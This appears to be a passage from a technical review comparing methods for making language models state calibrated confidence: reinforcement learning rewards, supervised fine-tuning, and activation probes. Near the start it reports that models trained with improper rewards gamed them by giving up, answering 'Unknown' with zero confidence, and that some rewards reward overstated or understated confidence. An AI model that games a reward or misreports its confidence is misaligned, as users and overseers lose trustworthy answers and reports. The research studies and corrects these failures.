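| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Scaled-down logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

With the doubled squared error, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy reading questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if training favoured failure mainly where success was unlikely. By the end of training with unsafe rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That can be the right answer when a question has missing passages, but on the advanced maths problems the model gave up almost entirely, even on an easy group where a model rewarded only for correctness got more than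 half right. Rewards for calibration alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset.

Accuracy on the hard general maths problems barely changed with the doubled squared error, although the model solved well under half of them. So an unsafe reward doesn't always lead to gaming, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it does. A developer who tested such a reward on only one dataset could easily miss the problem.

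Safe rewards can differ in which mistakes they penalise most. One gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence, so it penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Across three small models, training with rewards of this kind generally reduced overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on advanced maths, where the model often failed to follow the answer format. Safe rewards also didn't guarantee good training. Training with the reward above led to a score of only 33.1% on the easier advanced maths problems, about 20 points lower than with the correctness-only reward. At low confidence, it rewards a correct answer only slightly more than a wrong one, which may have made it hard to learn from.

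### Separating the two lessons

Ma and colleagues argue that even a safe reward such as RLCR can interfere with learning to solve problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with RLCR, it scored 32.8% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult US competition, compared with 40.0% with the correctness-only reward. On one set of coding problems, the figures were 26.7% and 32.0%.

Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident, the gradients for accuracy and calibration, the directions of change that would most improve each, conflict. They explain that a model's correct responses also tend to be its more confident ones, so making correct responses more likely raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence.

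This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. The conflict may also be easier to avoid than it sounds. The derivation treats the model's accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, but higher accuracy would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to one question, compares each reward with the group's average, and applies the result to every token in the response. Suppose two responses contain the same correct solution, but one states 50% confidence and the other 100%. RLCR gives the first a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, so training favours the second solution over the first, although the two are identical.

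Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the two parts of a response separate scores:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer tokens get a score based only on whether the answer is correct.
3. The confidence tokens get a score based on how far the stated confidence is from a target.
4. The program compares each score with the group's average and uses it to adjust only the matching tokens.

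The target mixes the group's success rate with the correctness of the individual answer, like the half-and-half target in the previous section.

These are the averages over five sets of maths problems, with the model stating its confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

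DCPO had the best accuracy and calibration, but RLCR's accuracy was on average less than one point below that of the correctness-only model. RLCR beat that model on three of the five sets and lost on the two AIME sets, which were the hardest. This pattern fits the RLCR formula, which rewards a correct answer with confidence q by 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence. At 10% confidence, that difference is only 0.2, and on very hard problems, differences in confidence can easily outweigh it.

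The comparison with correctness-only training also depends on the prompt. The model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, almost the same as DCPO. Much of DCPO's advantage may therefore come from learning to state confidence without making its answers worse.

In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Without the separate scores, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Using only the group's success rate as the target barely affected accuracy but raised ECE to 0.209.

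Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence score isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute error. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which attempts are right. With equal weights, the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 85% gives an average error of 0.15, while honestly stating 70% gives 0.21, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence. The good ECE suggests that this did limited damage in practice, perhaps because the model could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

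### Confidence levels the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Training therefore starts with few low-confidence responses to reward.

As the previous section explained, the training signal for a confidence level is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 90% with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. The expected penalty is 0.57 for writing 90% and 0.21 for writing 30%, so writing 30% is better. But the model's average penalty is currently 0.566, so the signal in favour of 30% is only 0.01 × (0.566 − 0.21), or about 0.0036. If the model wrote the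 two levels equally often, the signal would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong. In a group of eight responses, there is only about an 8% chance that the model will write 30% at least once.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve. The model shifted probability among the few confidence values it used most, which corrected its average confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

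Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response the half-and-half target. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model trains on the whole range of values. The reinforcement learning doesn't change.

They tried this with RLCR, DCPO and three other methods that reward calibrated confidence. ReDoubt trains confidence after the model has finished learning to solve problems, while CoCA and C3RL train both together. These are the averages over eight sets of maths problems:

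| Method | ECE alone | ECE with CalibSFT | AUROC alone | AUROC with CalibSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.782 | 0.851 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.811 | 0.870 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.807 | 0.856 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.684 | 0.797 |

Both measures improved for all five methods, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average. The model's confidence also tracked difficulty more closely. With RLCR, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight sets rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

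Much of the improvement in the confidence estimates came from the supervised stage, which by itself reduced ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. The reinforcement learning stage (RLCR) then raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.2% and improved AUROC further. Xie and colleagues recommend the opposite order, with a short supervised stage after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. Neither study compares the two orders directly.

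These results also complicate the case for DCPO. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR without the supervised stage got 65.3% of the maths problems right, compared with 64.2% for correctness-only training and 64.7% for DCPO. DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR but also a lower AUROC. Both studies used Qwen3-8B, but their problem sets and training set-ups differed. Whether RLCR reduces accuracy therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

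### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores the model's confidence only in its final answer. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also has the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound. When the answer is correct, the reward subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two confidence levels. When the answer is wrong, it subtracts a penalty for high confidence in the reasoning.

On maths problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way had an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.76 and 0.17 for RLCR. ECE (0.15 against 0.16) and accuracy were about the same. With Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, but ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.18 and accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

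With the extra penalties, the model no longer maximises its reward by stating its confidence honestly. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in the answer and about 40% in the reasoning. Rewarding understatement may improve calibration in a model that starts out overconfident, but a model that followed the incentive fully would become underconfident.

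## How well each approach tracks correctness on the same questions

Most of the experiments described so far tested one approach at a time, each with its own models and questions, so their scores don't show which approach works best. An ECE of 0.05 on trivia could be less impressive than 0.10 on competition maths. A fair comparison applies several methods to the same questions and scores them the same way.

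Three groups of researchers have come fairly close to this. Damani and colleagues compared a model trained with RLCR, their reward for calibrated confidence, with a probe and a separately trained classifier. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence, mainly on forecasting questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, probes and answer consistency. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, later repeated part of the RLCR comparison on newer models and got a different winner. These are the main results, with dashes for figures that the comparison doesn't include:

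| Test | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues: HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Stated, correctness-only training | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| | Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | Stated, RLCR training | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues: maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Stated, correctness-only training | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
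| | Linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| | Stated, RLCR training | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Xu and colleagues: HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | Separate classifier | 0.087 | 0.195 | 0.757 |
| | Stated, RLCR training | 0.100 | 0.244 | 0.596 |
| Sarfati and colleagues: forecasting, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Stated | 0.093 | – | 0.76 |
| | Probe | 0.044 | – | 0.76 |
| Sarfati and colleagues: forecasting, GLM-4.7-Flash | Stated | 0.287 | – | 0.669 |
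| | Probe | 0.054 | – | 0.768 |
| Sarfati and colleagues: forecasting, GLM-4.5-Air | Stated | 0.255 | – | 0.691 |
| | Probe | 0.102 | – | 0.783 |
| Sarfati and colleagues: maths, Qwen3-8B after DCPO training | Stated, recalibrated | 0.125 | – | – |
| | Token probability of the response | – | – | 0.865 |
| | Probe | 0.143 | – | 0.929 |
| Ghosh and colleagues: facts and maths, small Qwen2.5 models | Stated | 0.037 | 0.171 | – |
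| | Probe | 0.050 | 0.152 | – |
| | Answer consistency | 0.070 | 0.147 | – |

### RLCR against a probe and a separate classifier

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. Damani and colleagues tested every method on the same 1,000 questions, each with eight passages that included the two needed. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly. Every method except RLCR used answers from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only for correctness, while RLCR used answers from its own model. The two models were about equally accurate, at 63.0% for the correctness-trained model and 62.1% for the RLCR model.

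The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence to its answer for it to complete. The sentence began "Thinking time ended" and stopped where the confidence should go. The model almost always gave 90% or more. The probe was a linear classifier on this model's final-layer activations. The separate classifier was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on graded responses to read a question and a response and estimate the chance that the answer was right.

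RLCR has the lowest ECE, at 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the classifier, 0.10 for the probe and 0.37 for prompted confidence. Its lead is smaller on the other metrics. The Brier scores of RLCR and the classifier differ by only 0.01, and their AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.66 each have a margin of error of about 0.04. Giving every answer a 63% chance of being correct would produce a Brier score of 0.233. The probe's 0.24 is no better than that, and RLCR's 0.21 is only about a tenth lower.

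This was a weak probe, so its result is limited evidence about probes in general. It was linear and read only the final layer, while the probing studies described earlier often got their best results from layers before the last.

RLCR's advantage over the classifier seems to depend on the model writing an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23, both slightly worse than the classifier's. This test may be too harsh, because the model had always written an analysis during training. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis barely helped, and its ECE was still 0.34. The model therefore needed the calibration reward as well as the analysis.

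Another experiment came closer to comparing methods on the same answers. The researchers trained the correctness-only model further with a reward for calibration alone, applied only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53, much like the linear probe's. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to state confidence may help each other.

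On six other question sets, average ECE was 0.46 for prompted confidence, 0.38 for the probe, 0.24 for the classifier and 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR led more clearly at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier and 0.53 for the probe.

Some question sets reverse the average ranking. On common-sense questions, which the models got about 91% right, prompted confidence had an ECE of 0.09 and RLCR had 0.30. The correctness-only model nearly always reports high confidence, which happened to match its high accuracy on this set. On a set of obscure facts, where accuracy was about 12%, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34, while a second version of the classifier, trained on squared error, had 0.06.

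In the maths experiment, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was much better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 only when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Xu and colleagues suspected that classifiers had lost to RLCR in earlier work partly because they had trained for too long. As one classifier trained, its error on the training questions kept falling, but its Brier score on other subjects worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. They therefore shortened the training, and the resulting classifiers beat RLCR on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all four tests on familiar kinds of question. These tests covered two models, each trained on either HotpotQA or maths. The largest gap was on maths with Qwen3-8B, where AUROC was 0.862 for the classifier and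 0.625 for RLCR. On unfamiliar subjects, the classifier ranked answers at least as well as RLCR in all four tests, but RLCR had the lower ECE in two of them.

Overtraining is a plausible explanation for the original result, but Xu and colleagues didn't retrain the original classifier to check. RLCR's weak ranking on HotpotQA doesn't seem to be specific to the repeat experiment, since Damani and colleagues got a similar AUROC, 0.58, when they tried it with Qwen3-8B. On maths, RLCR ranked answers much better in the CalibSFT experiments described in the previous section, so the comparison with the classifier may understate how well RLCR can do on maths.

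The result also doesn't quite support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a model's internal representations contain richer information about confidence than its words. Their classifier is a second model with eight billion parameters, all of which are trained, and it takes the question and the response as input. The experiment shows that a trained classifier can track correctness better than a model's report on itself. But the classifier may have found its evidence in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra information was in the activations of the model that answered.

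Xu and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They alternated between training the answering model and the classifier, and rewarded the model when the classifier predicted well whether its response was correct. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, AUROC improved from 0.757 to 0.800 and the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.184, but ECE worsened from 0.087 to 0.107.

### Probes against stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues gave probes a better chance to do well. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which built the forecasting model in their main test. The model reads news articles, predicts answers to questions such as which stadium will host a football match, and states the probability that its answer is right. The test had 302 questions, with ten responses to each.

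Stated confidence was a reasonably strong baseline here. The prompt told the model that it would be scored with a proper scoring rule and gave the formula, which is the RLCR reward minus 1. The probe and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe had less than half the ECE (0.044 against 0.093). Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts given about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those given about 75% came true 44% of the time.

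The covariance probe combined activations from the prompt and the reasoning at layer 21. It uses how activations vary together across tokens instead of just averaging them. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, also ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, so training on correctness doesn't guarantee a calibrated probe.

Two features of this test favour the probe. The researchers compared 756 combinations of layer, probe type and reading position and chose this one based on its results on the same 302 test questions, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated. They also trained the probe on thousands of graded forecasts but left the stated confidence uncorrected. The probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, and the overconfidence followed a simple pattern, so correcting the stated probabilities might have removed much of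 the gap.

For two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers chose the probes on separate validation questions. The probes had much lower ECE than stated confidence and ranked forecasts better. However, the probes used the model's reasoning, which often contained a draft answer or a probability before the final reply. When those responses were excluded, the probe's AUROC advantage over stated confidence was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so the probe may not rank that model's forecasts any better than its stated confidence does.

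In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that correcting a model's stated confidence eliminated a linear probe's calibration advantage on trivia. They asked Qwen3-14B 1,000 trivia questions, ten times each. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.178. The probe, trained on 10,000 other trivia questions and reading a middle layer at the last token before the answer, had an ECE of 0.015. The researchers then used graded trivia answers to remap the model's stated confidence without changing its order, which lowered its ECE to 0.013.

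Relabelling didn't improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and AUROC stayed at 0.825. It also didn't carry over to three other sets of factual questions, where the relabelled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274.

Fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking on the trivia questions. Xi and colleagues trained one copy of the model with ConfTuner, which applies a Brier-score loss to the confidence tokens, and this copy had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.913. For their own method, they replaced the confidence in the model's written reasoning with the probe's average score for the question, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.930, and it no longer needed the probe. The Brier scores were 0.184 for the original stated confidence, 0.128 after relabelling, 0.100 with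 ConfTuner and 0.090 with the probe's scores as targets.

A model already trained for calibration is harder for a probe to outperform. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards answers and confidence separately. They fitted a probe to the model's activations at the last token before the final answer, using 3,999 maths problems, and tested it on 145 competition problems with four attempts at each.

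The probe was best at ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929. The token probabilities of the whole response were next at 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher than that. On calibration, the probe did slightly worse than stated confidence that the researchers had recalibrated on graded answers, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.125. The size of this gap is unclear, because the two figures differ by 0.018 but the paper reports a difference of 0.040.

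The probe had a larger lead on the version of Qwen3-8B without DCPO training. Its AUROC was 0.894, versus 0.752 for token probabilities, and its ECE was 0.083, versus 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities. This version didn't state its confidence. Training for calibration therefore seems to have reduced the probe's advantage but not removed it.

### Stated confidence, probes and answer consistency

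Ghosh and colleagues set out their hypotheses and pass marks before running their main tests. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions, three on facts and three on maths. They used 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set.

The researchers first checked whether different ways of asking measure the same thing. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. In the last case, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between each pair of measures. The actual correlations were 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between percentages and the choice to answer.

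The percentages hardly varied, which is one reason for the weak correlations. Of 15,000 responses, 13,121 gave 90% or more. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given such a high percentage. Under this scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, so either the percentages didn't reflect the confidence the models acted on or the models didn't take the penalty into account. Larger models may be more consistent, but for these small ones a result for "stated confidence" applies only to the way they were asked for it.

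For the main comparison, the researchers converted the five labels into fixed probabilities and measured answer consistency from ten samples per question. They then recalibrated the scores within each combination of model and question set. All three methods had scores for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on these questions, but it was also the worst at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Its resolution, which measures this separation, was 0.032, compared with 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for answer consistency. Stating 28% every time, which is the share of answers that were correct, would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on this by 15%, the probe by 25% and answer consistency by 28%. Answer consistency was only slightly better than the probe and required about ten times as much computation.

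The differences in ECE are less reliable. With 10 bins instead of 15, stated confidence and the probe almost tie. In the pre-registered test, which used more questions but not the same ones for every method, the gap between the best and worst ECE was 0.007, with an interval that included zero. Much of the low ECE for stated confidence also comes from recalibration, which pulled the scores towards the success rate, so they never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations.

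The probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last token of the prompt and so couldn't evaluate the answer itself. It was also trained to predict whether the model's samples would disagree, not whether its answer would be correct. A probe trained on correctness might have done better.

Ghosh and colleagues also studied the questions on which the signals disagreed. Before recalibration, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe's score was only 0.09. The researchers expected distinct types of disagreement, depending on the question. Using a cut-off of 50%, they counted 86 cases of low stated confidence with high answer consistency, and 9 of the reverse. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that the models understate their confidence about ten times as often as they overstate it.

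The cut-off largely created this pattern, because recalibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 50% and so could hardly ever count as high. In an earlier run of the analysis, all 90 cases of hedging came from two combinations of model and question set, and all 9 cases of bluffing came from one. When the researchers dropped the cut-off and subtracted consistency from stated confidence, the average difference was −0.006. The size of the difference on each question had no detectable link to the question's length or to whether the question contained a year, other digits or several names.

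Tests of Llama 3.2 3B by Hobelsberger and colleagues also suggest that asking a model for its confidence ranks answers poorly. On trivia questions, AUROC was 0.700 for stated confidence, 0.793 for answer consistency and 0.841 for the token probability of the whole answer. However, the prompts and answers differed between runs. Accuracy was 50% for stated confidence, 51% for consistency and 61% for token probability, so part of the AUROC gap may come from the answers rather than the method.

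### Why the rankings differ

The same names cover very different methods in these experiments. "Probe" can mean a linear classifier on one layer or a more complex one that combines thousands of tokens, and "stated confidence" can be a raw number or one that researchers have corrected with an answer key:

| Comparison | What the probe reads | What the probe learned to predict | Stated confidence |
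| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Final layer | Correctness | Raw |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasting | Layer 21, across the prompt and reasoning | Correctness | Raw |
| Sarfati and colleagues, maths after DCPO | Layer 21, last token before the answer | Correctness | Raw and recalibrated |
| Xi and colleagues | Middle layer, last token before the answer | Correctness | Raw and recalibrated |
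| Ghosh and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Disagreement between samples | Recalibrated |

Probes are better calibrated than raw stated confidence largely because they are trained on graded answers. In all three studies that used graded answers to recalibrate stated confidence, its ECE on the main test was as low as the probe's or slightly lower. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better in each study.

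The choice of metric can therefore change which method ranks best. In the HotpotQA experiment, the token probability of the answer had the best AUROC of any method, 0.72, and almost the worst ECE, 0.36. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token score need not be. If token probability had been corrected using the graded answers that the probe and classifier received, it might have been a strong competitor. A correction that flattens the scores can cause the opposite problem, a low ECE with a poor AUROC. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which tests confidence estimates for AI agents, doesn't highlight the best ECE in one of its comparisons because methods that flatten their scores could get an ECE close to zero.

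Probe design matters most for ranking. The linear probe on the final layer and the fine-tuned classifier both learned from graded answers, but on the same HotpotQA answers the probe's AUROC was 0.55 and the classifier's was 0.66. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, even linear probes beat stated confidence when researchers chose the best layer, though the gains were modest in maths.

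A high AUROC can overstate how well a probe judges individual answers, because it reflects both how well the probe identifies questions the model can answer and how well it separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues measured the second ability separately by comparing only answers to the same question. On this measure, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral 3 8B, lower than its overall AUROC on every question set. Using the probe to pick the best of several answers worked about as well as a majority vote.

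## Whether probes read self-knowledge or clues in the text

A probe that predicts a model's errors might be detecting an internal representation of whether the model's answer is correct. It might also have learned only that questions about obscure subjects are hard, or that half-finished answers are usually wrong. Activations encode the question and the answer, so a probe can use these clues even if the model doesn't represent its answer as wrong.

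Researchers disagree about how much such clues contribute to a probe's success. Azaria and Mitchell, and Orgad and colleagues, took the success of probes as evidence that models represent whether what they write is true. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that the published scores reflect both the model's self-knowledge and information in the question.

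The dispute involves two separate issues: whether a model has information about its own correctness, and whether its output hides that information. Different controls bear on each:

| Control | What it uses | What it means if the probe does no better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | The question, and the answer if there is one | The probe may be reading the text |
| Difficulty baseline | Simple facts such as subject, length and number of steps | The probe may be spotting hard questions |
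| Another model's activations | A different model's processing of the same question | The signal may not be specific to this model |
| Output probabilities | The model's own token scores | The information isn't hidden |

Researchers can also compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Since the question is the same, the probe can't use its difficulty to tell the two answers apart.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

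Seo and colleagues used a very small text model, with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier was not given Llama's activations or answers, but it had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of factual questions.

It could do this because Llama was much better at some subjects than others, and because yes/no questions are easier to guess. Flaws in the answer keys also helped. If a key lists only one of several valid answers, Llama will often be marked wrong on that type of question, even when its answer is valid.

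On one set, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations had 0.888. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that no subject in the test set appeared in training. The classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. They treat the difference between the two scores as the model's self-awareness, but this is a rough measure, since a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap. Llama's token probabilities, a simpler signal, did better than the probe on this split, with an AUROC of 0.731 when the prompt told Llama to answer in one word.

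A probe can also score well by recognising recent years if a test combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore added obscure older questions, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. The baselines for these 784 questions used their wording, length, subject and expected difficulty.

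For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy at predicting correct answers was only 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline, a difference within the noise. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points below. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions.

Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the smaller one. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, which might have strengthened the signal. One weakness is that Qwen3-1.7B graded every model's answers, including Llama's.

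Long written reasoning offers more clues than a short question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier eleven features of Qwen3's reasoning on hard maths problems, such as how often it checked its work or backtracked. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while a probe of the model's hidden states had 0.81 for both. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, though, so the probe had picked up something those features missed.

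### Borrowing another model's activations

If a model has private information about whether it will be right, its own activations should predict its success better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own activations and the others using the other models' activations.

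On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a sign that Gemma will answer correctly is usually a sign that Llama will too.

The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better than another model's, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In maths, a model's own activations still had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model remembers, while success in maths depends more on the problem.

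The advantage on factual questions was small, at most about 0.03 in AUROC when averaged over layers. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions. This is some evidence of private information, but the probes are far too weak to be useful error detectors.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues designed a task that leaves few clues in the answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in 600 trials. In the other 600, a single edit had made it false, usually by reversing a positive or negative statement.

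The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for arguments whose logical structure was not in the probe's training data. Because the model always answered YES, the probe detected the model's errors with the same AUROC.

The text alone did not explain this result. The number of words shared by the premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text model gave 0.642. Some false conclusions did sound implausible, and a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the model's input. The clearest evidence comes from edits that swapped who did what but kept the same words. The probe scored 0.915 on these with the premises and 0.592 without them, so most of its success depended on how the conclusion related to the premises.

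The model's output scores also contained this information. The model answered YES in every trial because its score for YES was always higher than its score for NO, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Without any probe or training, the size of this gap distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887.

Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, so that only differences above that value counted as YES. They fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median difference as the threshold worked just as well and required no graded answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, mostly by centring the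 scores on zero.

The probe's advantage over the output scores nearly disappeared in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, fitted threshold | AUROC, YES minus NO | AUROC, probe | Probe's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

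The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, largely because 113 of the 8B answers contained neither YES nor NO. The probes' advantages at 4B and 8B are tiny partly because an output score with an AUROC of 0.98 leaves a probe little room to do better. The 4B model's probe was still correct on 63% of the 82 trials the model got wrong.

### Concealed, mis-thresholded or absent

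Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers reveal nothing about what it has worked out:

- **Concealed:** a probe can find the right verdict, but the output scores are near chance. Recovering the verdict requires access to the activations.
- **Mis-thresholded:** the output scores rank the cases well but all fall on the same side of the threshold. Moving the threshold fixes this.
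- **Absent:** neither the probe nor the output scores do much better than chance, so there is little for a linear probe to recover.

The 0.6B model's logic answers suffered mainly from a misplaced decision threshold, though the model also had a little information that its answers didn't reflect. To check that their method could also detect when a model lacks the information, the researchers had the same model follow an ant's moves around a grid and judge a statement about where the ant ended up. The false end points were the true end points of other routes, so the model couldn't judge a statement from the position alone.

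The model again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the information was almost absent. On routes of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests the model had computed part of the answer but little of it had reached the output.

A model can also fail in a way that fits none of the three cases. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, its output scores had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. This means the scores separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would fix this, but moving the threshold can't.

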